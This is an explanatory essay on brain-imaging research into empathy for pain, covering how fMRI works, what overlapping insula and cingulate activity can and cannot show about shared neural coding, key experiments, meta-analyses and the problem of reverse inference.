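# Empathy for pain in brain imaging: overlapping activity versus shared neural coding

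## What it could mean for the brain to share another person's pain

Empathy for pain is a person's response to someone else's pain. It can be triggered by seeing a finger shut in a door, hearing about an operation, or learning from a signal on a screen that a partner is about to get an electric shock. Neuroscientists have studied it more than empathy for any other feeling, presumably because they can produce pain on demand in a laboratory and ask people to rate it. First-hand pain is pain from a stimulus on one's own body. The response to another person's pain is usually called vicarious pain, which can be misleading because the observer may not feel anything they would call pain.

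Since the early 2000s, brain imaging studies have found that first-hand and vicarious pain both increase activity in the anterior insula and the midcingulate cortex. A 2004 experiment on couples by Tania Singer and colleagues made the finding famous. Many concluded that the brain represents another person's pain with the same mechanisms it uses for first-hand pain. A 2025 review, *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, still holds that people seem to share emotions by activating the networks that serve the same emotions in themselves. Other researchers accept the imaging results but reject the conclusion. They disagree partly about the evidence, but also largely because different papers use the word "share" to mean quite different things.

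### What functional MRI measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, they use more oxygen. The local oxygen level dips briefly, then nearby vessels deliver more fresh blood than the neurons need. Oxygen-rich blood affects a magnetic field differently from oxygen-poor blood, and the scanner detects the difference. Researchers call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

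The scanner records the signal in small blocks of tissue called voxels, producing one number for each voxel every second or so. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, a primer for general readers, compares a voxel to a grain of rice and gives a total of about 150,000 in a typical brain. Weldon and Olman (2020), in *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*, give the usual voxel as 2 to 4 millimetres a side and the density of cortex as roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. At that density, a 2-millimetre cube holds about 400,000 neurons and a 4-millimetre cube more than three million. Estimates differ (the figures in *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* come to about a third of that density), but on any of them each measurement covers a very large number of neurons.

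The number means little until researchers compare it across conditions. *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* (Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm, 2026) uses a typical design, adopted from earlier work. On some trials the participant gets an electric shock, either painful or barely noticeable. On others a second person supposedly gets the shock, and the participant sees a picture of that person's face, pained or relaxed. The contrast for first-hand pain is the signal on painful-shock trials minus the signal on faint-shock trials. For vicarious pain, it is the signal on pained-face trials minus the signal on relaxed-face trials. A statistical model tests each contrast separately at every voxel, and the voxels that pass make up the activation map. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* describes this procedure as the field's gold standard. Researchers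 then compare the two maps and keep the voxels that pass both tests. According to *The anatomy of empathy* (Lockwood, 2016), most studies of felt and observed pain have relied on this step, called conjunction analysis.

Subtraction removes whatever the two conditions have in common, such as the sight of the screen, but leaves every difference between them. A painful shock hurts more than a faint one, and it also startles people, seizes their attention and makes them want to pull their hand away. A map labelled "pain" therefore includes activity related to all of these reactions.

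The BOLD signal that fMRI measures is an indirect guide to what neurons are doing. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) reviews simultaneous recordings of the BOLD signal and neural activity in the visual system of monkeys. The signal followed the input to an area and the processing inside it more than the area's output, and in some cases it stayed at full strength after the neurons had stopped firing. Logothetis adds that excitation and inhibition may be indistinguishable in the signal, and that its size is not a fair way to compare two tasks, even within one region. So two equally bright patches in the insula, one for a person's own pain and one for another's, are poor evidence of equal neural activity. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reports that oxygen use moved in the opposite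 direction to the signal in about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change. The mismatch was most common in the default mode network, which overlaps with the regions that are active when people think about other minds.

None of this is unique to pain research, and it is no reason to discard every activation map. But it is much safer to conclude that a region responds to both one's own pain and another person's than to conclude that it does the same thing for both.

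### Sensory and affective pain

The anterior insula is the front part of the insula, a region of cortex folded inward behind the temples. The midcingulate cortex, which many papers call the dorsal anterior cingulate, lies on the inner surface of the brain, where the two hemispheres face each other.

*What Is It like to Feel Another's Pain?* (de Vignemont and Jacob, 2012) separates a sensory component of pain (where it is and how strong) from an affective one (how unpleasant it is). In its example, someone with a toothache feels which tooth hurts and how badly, and also finds the pain horrible. The paper assigns the sensory component to the primary and secondary somatosensory cortex and the posterior insula. The primary somatosensory cortex has a map of the body, so pain in a hand and pain in a foot activate different spots. The paper assigns the affective component to the anterior insula,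 the cingulate, the thalamus and the brain stem, with no such map. Drugs and surgery can remove the unpleasantness and leave the sensation. In the extreme case, pain asymbolia, patients still identify what they feel as pain but do not seem to mind it.

Under this division, the obvious reading of the common activity in the anterior insula and midcingulate is that observers share how bad the pain is but not where it is.

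The division between sensory and emotional regions is less clear than this reading requires. *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain*, a review of human studies, links activity in the insula to the intensity of a painful stimulus, which is supposed to be a sensory feature. The usual explanation of asymbolia, damage to the insula, rests largely on six stroke patients whose lesions often extended into neighbouring cortex, and *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that nobody has replicated the result. Lockwood's account of the anatomy also complicates what counts as "the same region". The main pathway for pain signals from the spinal cord reaches the posterior insula and apparently not the anterior part. In the cingulate, the cortex inside the groove has strong links to motor areas, while the ridge beside it connects with regions that people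 use to think about others' mental states. First-hand pain mainly involves the groove, so a paper that reports activity "in the cingulate" for both kinds of pain may be combining adjacent areas with different connections.

### Simulation and inference

Simulation theory, an idea with a long history in the philosophy of mind, holds that people understand another's feeling by reusing their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* describes a person as using the resources that guide their own behaviour to represent someone else, and so not needing general knowledge about why people act as they do. The rival view is that people do have such knowledge, in the form of a tacit folk psychology, and use it to infer pain when they see a needle and a bare arm and hear a scream.

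De Vignemont and Jacob explain vicarious pain as a simulation, by analogy with visual imagery. In ordinary seeing, the visual system takes input from the retina and produces a percept. In visual imagery, the same system runs "off-line", taking input from memory and producing an image. They propose that vicarious pain likewise comes from running one's own pain system off-line, without an injury. Because that system has a sensory and an affective component, they expect two kinds of vicarious pain. In their example, a baby gets a vaccination. His six-year-old sister tenses up as though the needle were about to enter her own shoulder, which is the sensory kind. His mother suffers with him but does not imagine a needle in her own arm, which is the affective kind. As evidence for the sensory kind, they cite experiments in which people watched a needle go deep into a hand. The matching muscle in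 the observer's own hand became less excitable, as it does in real pain. Watching a needle go into a tomato had no such effect.

One might object that people imagine things at will but wince at someone else's injury automatically. De Vignemont and Jacob reply that some acts are neither fully deliberate nor fully automatic. For example, people start tapping a foot to music without deciding to, but they can stop if they choose.

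*Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) presents the case for the inferential account. Another person's pain can distress an observer through emotional systems other than the one for pain. It is also easier to ignore than one's own. In obedience experiments, many participants gave an innocent person fake shocks that they believed were real and painful, because an authority told them to. If the response to another's pain comes mostly from reflecting on that person's state, it should depend on the regions active when people consider others' thoughts and intentions. These include the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction (where the temporal and parietal lobes meet). A simulation account holds that the response depends mainly on the observer's own pain system.

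That test isn't quite clean, because a person can infer that someone is in pain first and react afterwards. Michael and Fardo make this point against de Vignemont and Jacob in *What (if anything) is shared in pain empathy?*. In the mechanism they criticize, the observer's affective component becomes active without the sensory activity the brain expects to accompany it, and the brain therefore attributes the pain to someone else. But in the experiments, an arrow or a face has already made clear who is in pain. Background knowledge about the sufferer also changes the size of the response, so the understanding may well come before the activity in the insula and cause it. A defender of simulation could make the weaker claim that the activity explains why observers feel something but has little to do with how they know about the other person's pain. I think that position is defensible, but it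 gives up much of what made the theory interesting.

### Four claims under one name

Braunstein and colleagues define shared neural representations as patterns of activation that the brain recruits both for a first-hand experience and for the empathic one. That wording covers several claims of very different strength:

1. Same region: first-hand and vicarious pain both raise average activity in the same place.
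2. Same pattern: across the voxels of that place, the arrangement of stronger and weaker signals carries the same information in both cases.
3. Same neurons: individual cells carry the same information about one's own pain and another's.
4. Same process: both experiences depend on one mechanism, so that changing one changes the other.

Finding that feeling pain and empathizing with another person's pain activate the same brain regions shows overlapping activity. Shared coding is a stronger claim, that both experiences involve a common pattern of activity or common neurons. Most of the difficulty lies in inferring shared coding from overlap.

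A voxel can show activity both when a person is hurt and when they see someone else hurt, even if no single neuron in it responds to both. Suppose a voxel contains 400,000 neurons. Of these, 40,000 fire only when the person is hurt, and another 40,000, mixed in among them, fire only when the person sees someone else hurt. Blood flow rises by the same amount in either case, so the voxel passes both statistical tests and appears on the conjunction map.

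Of two adjacent voxels, the left might hold 60,000 own-pain neurons and 20,000 other-pain neurons, and the right the reverse. Both voxels would be active in both conditions, with the same average of 40,000 active neurons per voxel. But first-hand pain would produce a strong signal on the left and a weak one on the right, and vicarious pain would produce the opposite pattern. Researchers can detect this difference by analysing the voxels jointly instead of averaging them. However, if the left voxel held 60,000 of each group and the right 20,000 of each, the two patterns would match perfectly even though the groups had no neurons in common.

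Overlapping activity could come from independent neural populations within one region. Michael and Fardo raise this concern on general grounds, and *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the standing explanations of the overlap. Conversely, a failure to find a common voxel pattern would not prove that no neurons are shared. If 2,000 neurons in a voxel responded to both one's own pain and another person's, the activity of tens of thousands of others could mask their signal.

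Testing whether the same process underlies people's own pain and their empathy for another's pain requires an intervention. Braunstein and colleagues point out that similar activation is only a correlation, and that a better test is to alter people's own pain and see whether their empathy changes with it. Krishnan and colleagues rely on the converse, which they call separate modifiability: if one manipulation changes only the first of two measures and another changes only the second, the measures probably reflect two processes. Neither inference is conclusive. A participant who believes they have swallowed a painkiller may assume that the shocks hurt everybody less. A drug might also act on two separate sets of neurons that carry the same receptor, so that both experiences change together without any common code.

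All four claims also raise the question of what the shared response represents. Braunstein and colleagues mention levels that range from general arousal, through pleasantness and unpleasantness, to features specific to one kind of feeling. Michael and Fardo suggest salience, the property of standing out and demanding attention. If a needle hurts Jim, it is salient to him. It becomes salient to Sue too if she takes his perspective, so the same regions could respond in both of them without any pain in common. This possibility is hard to dismiss because Liberati, Klöcker and colleagues (2016), in *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula Are Not Specific*, examined recordings from inside the head at 47 sites in the insula and found consistent responses to touch, sounds and sights as well as to painful stimuli. Neurons that code "something important is happening" would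 satisfy the same-neurons claim for almost any two striking events.

None of the four claims alone shows that an observer feels pain, so researchers have to ask observers directly. Li and colleagues use a questionnaire with 16 video clips of injections and minor sports injuries, and ask viewers whether they felt pain in their own bodies. As many as a quarter of people report feeling pain when they see others in pain. Some feel it in the matching part of their own body and describe it in sensory words, while others feel it in no particular place and describe it in emotional words. The remaining three quarters report no pain. Activity in the anterior insula is compatible with both possibilities that Li and colleagues leave open for this majority: a vicarious pain response that never reaches awareness, or a response that does not depend on the neural machinery of physical pain.

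## Experiments that found the same regions active for felt and observed pain

### Couples and electric shocks

Singer, Seymour and colleagues published their experiment on couples, *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain*, in *Science* in February 2004. They scanned women while their partners sat next to the scanner. Each person wore an electrode on one hand, and the woman could see the two hands side by side. A signal on a screen showed her who would get the next shock and whether it would be painful or too weak to hurt. This gave four conditions, with a painful or weak shock to either the woman or her partner. According to lecture slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, the sample was 16 people, with 20 trials in each condition and 18 minutes of scanning.

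On her partner's trials, the woman saw no wound. She had only a signal and her knowledge, from her own trials, of what the shock felt like. In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's interview *Feeling Others' Pain* (2013), Singer recalled that some people had expected her to find an "empty brain". Instead, several regions responded both when the woman was in pain and when the signal indicated her partner's pain: the anterior insula on both sides of the brain, the brainstem, the cerebellum and the rostral anterior cingulate (the part nearer the forehead). The posterior insula, the neighbouring secondary somatosensory cortex, the primary sensory and motor cortex, and the caudal anterior cingulate (further back) responded only to the woman's own pain.

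Singer and colleagues concluded that "only that part of the pain network associated with its affective qualities" mediates empathy.

The evidence for this claim is weaker than its wording implies. The experimenters took the label "affective" from earlier pain research rather than testing which regions it applies to, and their results fit it only roughly. Pain researchers usually counted the cingulate as affective, yet its caudal part responded only to the women's own pain. The cerebellum responded to both people's pain, though it is not an obvious candidate for processing unpleasantness. "Mediates" also implies causation, but the experimenters did not interfere with the insula or the cingulate to test for it.

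By the time of the 2013 interview, Singer's own interpretation had become stronger, moving beyond overlapping activity to shared coding. She said studies from many countries had confirmed that people use the cortical representations behind their own emotional experiences to understand what someone else feels, and that "we represent the feelings and needs of others in terms of our own."

The effect did not require the observer to love the person in pain, but its size depended on how the observer felt about that person. In *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*, Singer, Seymour and colleagues had men and women play an economic game against two actors, one of whom played fairly and one unfairly. They then scanned the volunteers while the actors received pain. The response depended on the preferences the volunteers had just learned, so observing pain did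 not determine it alone.

### Pinpricks and photographs

Also in 2004, India Morrison and colleagues ran an experiment without a loved one or a signal. They pricked 14 participants on the left middle finger with a sharp probe, about once a second for 15 seconds at a time, and pressed a cotton bud against the same finger for comparison. In a separate run, the participants watched videos of a hypodermic needle or a cotton bud touching a stranger's fingertip. The videos showed the stranger's hand but not the face.

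When the researchers compared felt and seen pricks across the whole brain, they found one area of overlap, in the right cingulate, and none in the anterior insula. This was a lenient test because it compared each kind of prick with rest, and watching a needle go into a finger differs in many ways from lying still with nothing to look at. A more persuasive test was limited to a small part of the cingulate where an earlier study had recorded pain-sensitive neurons in surgical patients. The signal there was higher for the needle than for the cotton bud, whether participants felt the objects or saw them. The primary somatosensory cortex, by contrast, responded to both objects on the participant's own finger and to neither on the screen.

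Afterwards the participants rated how unpleasant the real prick felt and how unpleasant the video looked, on a scale from 1 to 5. The prick averaged 2.15 and the video 3.15. With so few people the difference was not statistically significant, but watching was evidently no less unpleasant than being pricked. The cingulate may have responded to the unpleasantness common to both.

Philip Jackson, Andrew Meltzoff and Jean Decety (2005) showed participants photographs of hands and feet in situations likely to hurt, along with similar photographs in which nothing painful was happening. Participants judged how much pain the person in each picture would feel. The painful pictures produced more activity in the anterior cingulate and the anterior insula, and the cingulate response rose with the pain that participants attributed to the person. Jackson and colleagues did not inflict pain on the participants,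 so they identified the overlap with first-hand pain by comparing the participants' activity with locations that other laboratories had reported in other people. Studies of this kind cannot show that the same spot in one person's brain responds to both felt and observed pain.

### Signals compared with pictures

Most later experiments adapt one of these two designs. In a cue-based design, the participant learns from an abstract sign that someone is in pain. In a picture-based design, the participant sees an injury or a pained face.

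The great advantage of the signal is that the experimenter can match the two kinds of pain. The woman and her partner got shocks from the same sort of electrode, at the same two levels, on the same schedule. The screen looked much the same on every trial, so the sight of blood, needles or contorted limbs cannot explain the activity. But the participant cannot see the other person's pain, so she has to believe that the shock is real and work out, or imagine, what it is like. She has also just had the same shock herself, and expects more. If her insula responds to the partner's signal, she may be remembering her own last shock, or reacting to a sign that she has learned to associate with pain. Either response could depend on activity from her own pain and still differ from how people ordinarily respond to a stranger's injury.

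Pictures are closer to ordinary life. They show where the injury is and roughly how bad it is, and participants need no training to understand them. But a photograph of a knife cutting a finger differs from one of a knife cutting a cucumber in more than pain, because it may also be disgusting or frightening, and people look at it for longer. The felt stimulus also rarely matches the picture, since researchers can't ethically inflict serious injuries on volunteers. They usually pair pictures of injuries with heat or shocks, or with no felt pain at all. Morrison's matched pinpricks are an exception, possible because the pain was mild enough to inflict.

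An experiment's design affects whether empathy appears to include the sensory side of pain, the question in Singer's title. *Neural Mechanisms With Respect to Different Paradigms and Relevant Regulatory Factors*, a review of the field, holds that later work overturned the purely affective account. Several of its examples come from studies in which participants could see the injury. An electrical response over the primary somatosensory cortex changed when people saw a needle prick someone's hand, and pictures of painful situations suppressed a rhythm in the same region. When ten people in an fMRI study looked at such pictures and imagined the pain in their own bodies, the secondary somatosensory cortex became active along with the anterior insula and the cingulate.

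A signal on a screen probably does not activate somatosensory regions because it tells the observer very little about where the pain is. But seeing the injury is not enough by itself, since Morrison's participants watched a needle enter a fingertip and their primary somatosensory cortex did not respond. Instructions probably matter too, because people watching a video may not imagine pain in their own hand unless they are asked to. The description "affective but not sensory" therefore fits the results of the couples experiment but does not generalize well.

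### The same regions with different connections

In *Different circuits for different pain*, Zaki, Ochsner and colleagues (2007) asked whether the insula and cingulate work with the same other brain regions during felt and observed pain. They write in the introduction that every earlier study of this type had found both the insula and the cingulate active in both conditions, and they cite Morrison's study among them. This slightly overstates the evidence, because Morrison's study found overlap only in the cingulate.

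The researchers scanned 13 people. For first-hand pain, a device on the forearm delivered 20-second periods of heat, between 45 and 50°C, alternating with harmless warmth. The researchers adjusted the heat for each participant to cause pain of about 7 on a 10-point scale. For vicarious pain, the participants watched a two-minute video that included 17 injuries from sports, stunts and road accidents, such as a leg breaking in a football match. The rest of the video showed the same people doing harmless things and served as the comparison.

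Activity overlapped in the usual regions, the right anterior insula and the midcingulate, and also in parts of the thalamus and the frontal lobe. The cingulate overlap covered only 11 voxels of 2 millimetres a side after processing. That is less than a tenth of a cubic centimetre, or roughly the volume of two voxels as the scanner recorded them. Its peak was about 13 millimetres from Morrison's, by the published coordinates. Some of that distance may come from how each team fitted individual brains to a standard one, but "the cingulate" is clearly an imprecise label for where the overlap occurs.

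Zaki and colleagues then used the two shared regions as starting points, or seeds, and measured functional connectivity, meaning how closely activity elsewhere varied with activity in the seed. They looked within each person for regions whose signal tracked the seed's more closely in one condition than in the other. They also checked across people whether participants with a strong response in the seed had a strong response in some other region, and whether that correlation was stronger for one kind of pain.

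During first-hand pain, activity in the anterior insula varied with activity in the middle insula and the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain structure that helps control pain signals in the spinal cord. While participants watched videos of injuries, activity in the anterior insula and the cingulate varied instead with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which people use to judge others' beliefs and feelings. Both results appeared in both analyses. The link with the medial prefrontal cortex was almost absent when participants were in pain themselves. During the videos, cingulate activity also varied with activity in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the side of the brain that is active when people interpret others' movements. Across all the analyses, only one region, in the right temporal lobe, had the same link in both conditions.

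In the medial prefrontal cortex and the superior temporal sulcus, observed and felt pain differed only in how activity varied with activity in the cingulate and, for the prefrontal region, in the insula. Neither region was more active on average for observed pain than for felt pain, so a standard activation map would have missed this difference.

Zaki and colleagues give good reasons for caution. Twenty seconds of steady heat is simpler and more predictable than a series of sudden accidents. The superior temporal sulcus had been active in earlier experiments that used videos but not in those that used still pictures, so its link with the cingulate may have as much to do with moving bodies as with pain. The method also cannot show whether the prefrontal cortex drives the cingulate, the cingulate drives the prefrontal cortex, or another region drives both. Other reasons for caution are the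 small sample and the lenient statistical threshold, which the researchers did not correct for the number of places they searched.

Even a secure finding that the anterior insula is coupled with different regions during felt and observed pain would not rule out a common code. Such a difference is expected if the observer's pain system runs off-line, as de Vignemont and Jacob propose. The unpleasantness could have the same code in both cases but arise through different pathways. Zaki and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that the insula and cingulate may support negative feeling in both conditions and interact with the prefrontal cortex only when the observer takes another person's perspective.

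But they also describe how one region could do different jobs. Because the cingulate is linked to motor areas, its activity might reflect an urge to make the pain stop. It might equally reflect the effort of holding still, which means not pulling the arm away during the heat and not looking away from a broken leg during the video. A scanner would record a stronger signal in each case. The connectivity results slightly favour the possibility that the cingulate does different work in each condition, but they do not establish it.

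### What average activity can establish

Average activation is good evidence that the anterior insula can respond without input from injured tissue. The woman's anterior insula responded when the signal announced her partner's shock, even though no current passed through her own hand. This result has held up well. *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing*, which pools results from more than a thousand participants, reports consistent activity in the anterior insula and midcingulate for observed pain.

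The design can also show that felt and observed pain affect a region differently. In Morrison's experiment, for example, the primary somatosensory cortex responded strongly to felt pain and not at all to observed pain. A missing response is weaker evidence than a strong one, though, because a small effect is easy to miss in 14 or 16 people.

Overlap is harder to interpret, partly because researchers usually blur a scan before analysing it, mixing each voxel's signal with its neighbours' to reduce noise and allow for differences between people's brains. According to the NIMH slides, Singer's team used a blur of 10 millimetres, several times the width of a typical voxel. If a woman's own pain activated one patch of cortex and her partner's pain activated another patch 5 millimetres away, blurring would spread each patch across the other, and the two maps would overlap. Averaging across people,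 whose folds of cortex never line up exactly, blurs the result further. Morrison and Downing (2007) took up this problem in *Organization of felt and seen pain responses in anterior cingulate cortex*, asking whether the joint activity comes from a shared substrate.

Even with sharper images, researchers would not know what the activity represents. Morrison and colleagues suggested in 2004 that the response to another's pain might be a special case of anticipation, because the same part of the cingulate is active when people wait for a painful stimulus. A needle moving towards a finger is a threat even when the finger is someone else's. In *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020) cite unspecific processes such as arousal as a reason to analyse patterns across voxels instead.

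Singer and colleagues also found that the anterior insula and anterior cingulate responded more to a partner's pain in women who scored higher on questionnaires about how strongly they react to other people's feelings. Many readers found this evidence convincing. The highest correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the scores predicted brain activity perfectly.

That correlation is probably too high. A scan contains tens of thousands of voxels, and some will correlate strongly with any questionnaire by chance. If researchers choose the voxels with the strongest correlation and then report the correlation in those voxels, the result is partly due to chance. According to the NIMH slides, the paper on the couples experiment was among the first three that the psychologist Edward Vul singled out in a critique of this practice, but it is difficult to say exactly how the three teams analysed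 their data.

Small samples inflate correlations even when researchers choose the voxels fairly. With 16 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant in a single test. If the true correlation were 0.3, which would be respectable for a questionnaire, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five, and the observed correlation would then be at least 0.5. Yarkoni (2009) simulated 10,000 tests of a small fMRI study with no selection problem, and the significant correlations averaged 0.69, well above the true value. Even with no allowance for selection, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.72 correlation in 16 people runs from about 0.35 to 0.90.

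Even a precise correlation in a thousand couples would provide little evidence about shared coding, because it relates questionnaire scores to the brain's response to a partner's pain and leaves out the response to the women's own pain. A woman who worries a lot about her partner will probably both describe herself as empathic and pay close attention when the screen shows that the next shock is for the partner. These tendencies would raise the correlation whether or not her insula uses the same code for the shocks she gets herself.

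## Meta-analyses: how reliable the overlap is and how specific to pain

Experiments on 13 or 16 people can easily produce chance findings. If the overlap between first-hand and vicarious pain is real, it should still appear when researchers pool dozens of such experiments in a meta-analysis. The two main ways to pool brain scans differ in how much of each study's data they keep.

A coordinate-based meta-analysis uses only the peaks, the points where the difference between conditions was greatest. Papers usually list these, each as three coordinates in a standard brain. The usual method, activation likelihood estimation (ALE), treats each peak as the centre of a small blurred ball because its true position is uncertain. Combining the balls from all the studies gives each voxel a score, which is high if many studies reported a peak at or near it. A computer then scatters the peaks at random,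 often thousands of times, and the researchers keep only the places where the real peaks cluster more than the scattered ones.

The resulting map shows how consistently studies report activation at a location, not how strongly that location responds. An activation that covers half the insula may enter the analysis as a single peak, just as a tiny one would. A region where activity rose slightly in every study but never passed the statistical threshold does not enter at all. Kwon, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes*, also warn that blurred peaks can produce convergence where none exists.

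An image-based meta-analysis pools whole maps, with a value for every voxel in every study. It can detect small effects that recur across studies and compare their sizes. But researchers have to get the maps from the original teams, so these analyses tend to include far fewer studies.

### Regions common to first-hand and vicarious pain

In *Meta-analytic evidence for common and distinct neural networks*, Lamm, Decety and Singer (2011) analysed whole-brain maps from nine fMRI studies and peak coordinates from 32. They found a core network for empathy for pain in the anterior insula on both sides and part of the cingulate, which overlapped with activity during first-hand pain. They linked this network to "global feeling states" and to guiding behaviour, functions much broader than pain.

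The image-based analysis also confirmed that brain activity depends on the experimental design. Pictures of injured body parts activated parietal and premotor areas involved in understanding actions more strongly than abstract signals did. Abstract signals produced stronger activity in areas involved in thinking about mental states, including the temporoparietal junction. Only the pictures activated somatosensory areas, which fits the lack of somatosensory activity in the couples experiment.

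Nicholas Fallon, Carl Roberts and Andrej Stancak compared observed and first-hand pain more directly in *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing* (2020). They pooled activation peaks from 39 studies in which 1,112 people saw others in pain, and compared them with peaks from 180 studies in which 2,605 people received painful stimuli. Of the 39 studies, 34 contributed to a cluster around the left anterior insula and 23 to one in the midcingulate. Based on the published volumes, about four-fifths of the insula and cingulate clusters for observed pain also lay within the map for first-hand pain.

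That is strong evidence of overlap, though some overlap was likely because the map for first-hand pain is so large. It covers the insula from front to back, the primary and secondary somatosensory cortex, the thalamus, and parts of the prefrontal and premotor cortex. The map may be this large partly because the studies of first-hand pain compared a painful stimulus with a baseline. Comparing it with a harmless stimulus would have cancelled out activity related to touch, warmth or attention. The studies of observed pain did use a harmless comparison, setting each painful scene against a similar one without pain.

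Fallon and colleagues also found extensive differences. First-hand pain produced more consistent activity than observed pain in the posterior insula and the somatosensory cortex on both sides. These clusters total about 14 cubic centimetres, compared with 16 for the overlap in the insula and cingulate. Two small patches of the midcingulate were also more consistently active during first-hand pain, so the midcingulate contains both shared activity and differences. Observed pain produced more consistent activity in the supramarginal gyrus (in the parietal lobe), the inferior frontal gyrus, and a region towards the back of the brain that is sensitive to the sight of body parts. Simply seeing a hand can't explain that last result, because the harmless scenes showed the same body parts.

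The team had expected observed pain to activate the temporoparietal junction too, but it did not. They suggest that looking at an injury requires little deliberate perspective-taking. This result does not fit well with the inferential account of vicarious pain, which holds that observers rely heavily on brain regions used to think about other minds. But the team excluded experiments with abstract signals, in which Lamm and colleagues did find activity in the temporoparietal junction. A method that counts activation peaks can also easily miss a weak response.

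Fallon and colleagues think the overlap supports theories in which empathy includes some shared representation, but they add that it does not necessarily imply the same psychological representation. Looking back on the field, Lamm (2019) likewise calls the shared-representations account "one influential view", which the robust overlap of activations initially fuelled.

### Observed pain compared with other kinds of distress

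If the anterior insula and midcingulate respond to another person's pain because they represent pain, they should respond less to another person's sadness or fear. Timmers, Park and colleagues tested this in *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?* (2018), using activation peaks from 128 studies. They compared 72 contrasts in which people observed or imagined someone in pain with 60 in which the other person was in some other negative state.

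The two sets of results looked very similar. Both included the left anterior insula, the left midcingulate, the thalamus and the amygdala. Several regions were more consistently active for pain, including the middle part of the insula on both sides, a larger area of the midcingulate, and the primary somatosensory cortex, while none was more consistently active for the other negative states.

Those extra regions may not be specific to empathy for pain. The middle insula is the best candidate, because it lies closer to where pain signals from the body arrive. Timmers and colleagues suggest a gradient in the insula and cingulate, with activity extending further back when people observe pain than when they observe other distress, and further still when they feel pain themselves. They also suggest that pain could simply evoke a stronger response than the other states. The pain studies also contributed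 more peaks (874 against 678), which makes it easier to find a region that favours pain. Since the analysis did not include first-hand experience, it does not establish whether the middle insula does the same thing when people observe pain as when they feel it.

Seeing someone in pain may also signal danger to the observer, for example from an attacker or from broken glass on the floor. Timmers and colleagues point out that the same is true of seeing someone afraid, but less clearly of seeing someone sad. In an experiment on empathy, a response in regions that prepare movement could therefore reflect self-protection.

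The response also depends on what observers see and what they are asked to think about. In *A meta-analysis of neuroimaging studies on pain empathy*, Jauniaux, Khatibi and colleagues (2019) found activity in the core network for both injured body parts and pained faces, whichever perspective the observer took. But body parts produced more activity in the anterior insula and the parietal lobe than faces did, and the left insula was more active when tasks directed people's attention to themselves rather than to the other person. So the anterior insula may respond partly to how much observers relate the scene to themselves.

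More recent meta-analyses have addressed narrower questions. Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2025), in *The functional brain networks of intergroup empathy bias*, pooled 19 studies of how people empathize differently with members of their own group and with outsiders. Peaks converged in the left anterior insula and the medial prefrontal cortex. This adds to the evidence that the insula matters in experiments on empathy, but it has little bearing on whether the insula's response is specific to pain.

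The agreement between these analyses is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on much of the same literature and depend on what researchers chose to publish. To reduce one source of bias, Timmers and Fallon both excluded studies that had examined only a few preselected regions, since a team that looks only at the insula will never report a peak anywhere else. The overlap is still about as well established as anything in this field, but it is much less clear what the overlapping activity represents.

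### Inferring pain from brain activity

Many arguments for shared pain use what psychologists call reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from brain activity. An example is concluding that a person is probably in pain, or in something like it, because their midcingulate is active. This does not follow from the forward inference that the midcingulate is usually active when people are in pain, just as most people washing their hands are not surgeons, even though nearly all surgeons wash their hands.

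Bayes' rule gives the relation between the two:

P(pain | active) = P(active | pain) × P(pain) ÷ P(active)

The term on the left is the probability that a study involved pain, given that the region was active. Calculating it requires knowing how often the region is active during pain, how common pain is among the studies, and how often the region is active overall.

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 imaging studies are about pain, and that a region is active in 80% of the pain studies (32) and 20% of the other 960 (192). Only 32 of the 224 studies in which the region is active are about pain, so the probability of pain given activity is about 14%, even though the region is four times as likely to be active in a pain study as in any other. If half of the 1,000 studies were about pain, the same region would be active in 400 pain studies and 100 others, and the probability would be 80%. The difference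 comes entirely from the starting proportion of pain studies, which statisticians call the prior.

The insula and cingulate are poor indicators of pain because so many other things activate them. Evidence for this comes largely from Neurosynth, an automated database that collects activation peaks from published studies, along with the words each paper uses most often. Krishnan and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,500 studies in Neurosynth in which the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate (also called the midcingulate) were among the regions most often reported as active across all kinds of tasks. A later version of the database contains more than 11,000 studies, of which 647 report activity within 8 millimetres of one point in the cingulate.

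### The dispute over the cingulate

Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, used the same database to argue almost the opposite. They agreed that pain, conflict, effort and many other things activate the dorsal anterior cingulate, but said that this is forward inference and cannot establish what the region does. They wanted the reverse, the probability of each mental process given activity in the region, and Neurosynth seemed large enough to provide it. They also saw an advantage over experiments that train a computer to tell pain from no pain, because success in those leaves open whether the region would respond equally well to a task the experiment did not include.

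Lieberman and Eisenberger picked eight evenly spaced points along the cingulate and measured how strongly activity at each was associated with the words "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience". The evidence for pain passed the threshold at seven points, and at all seven it was significantly stronger than the evidence for any other word. Conflict passed the threshold at one point, and the other two words at none. The anterior insula showed a similar preference for pain. They concluded that pain best described the cingulate region's function, though they thought pain might be one example of a wider class of survival-related goals.

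They also had a good explanation for why earlier researchers had found the region active in almost everything. When they searched for the location that papers call "dACC", the strongest result was just above the cingulate, in an area that helps to plan movement. Some of the activity that made the cingulate look unselective may have come from that area.

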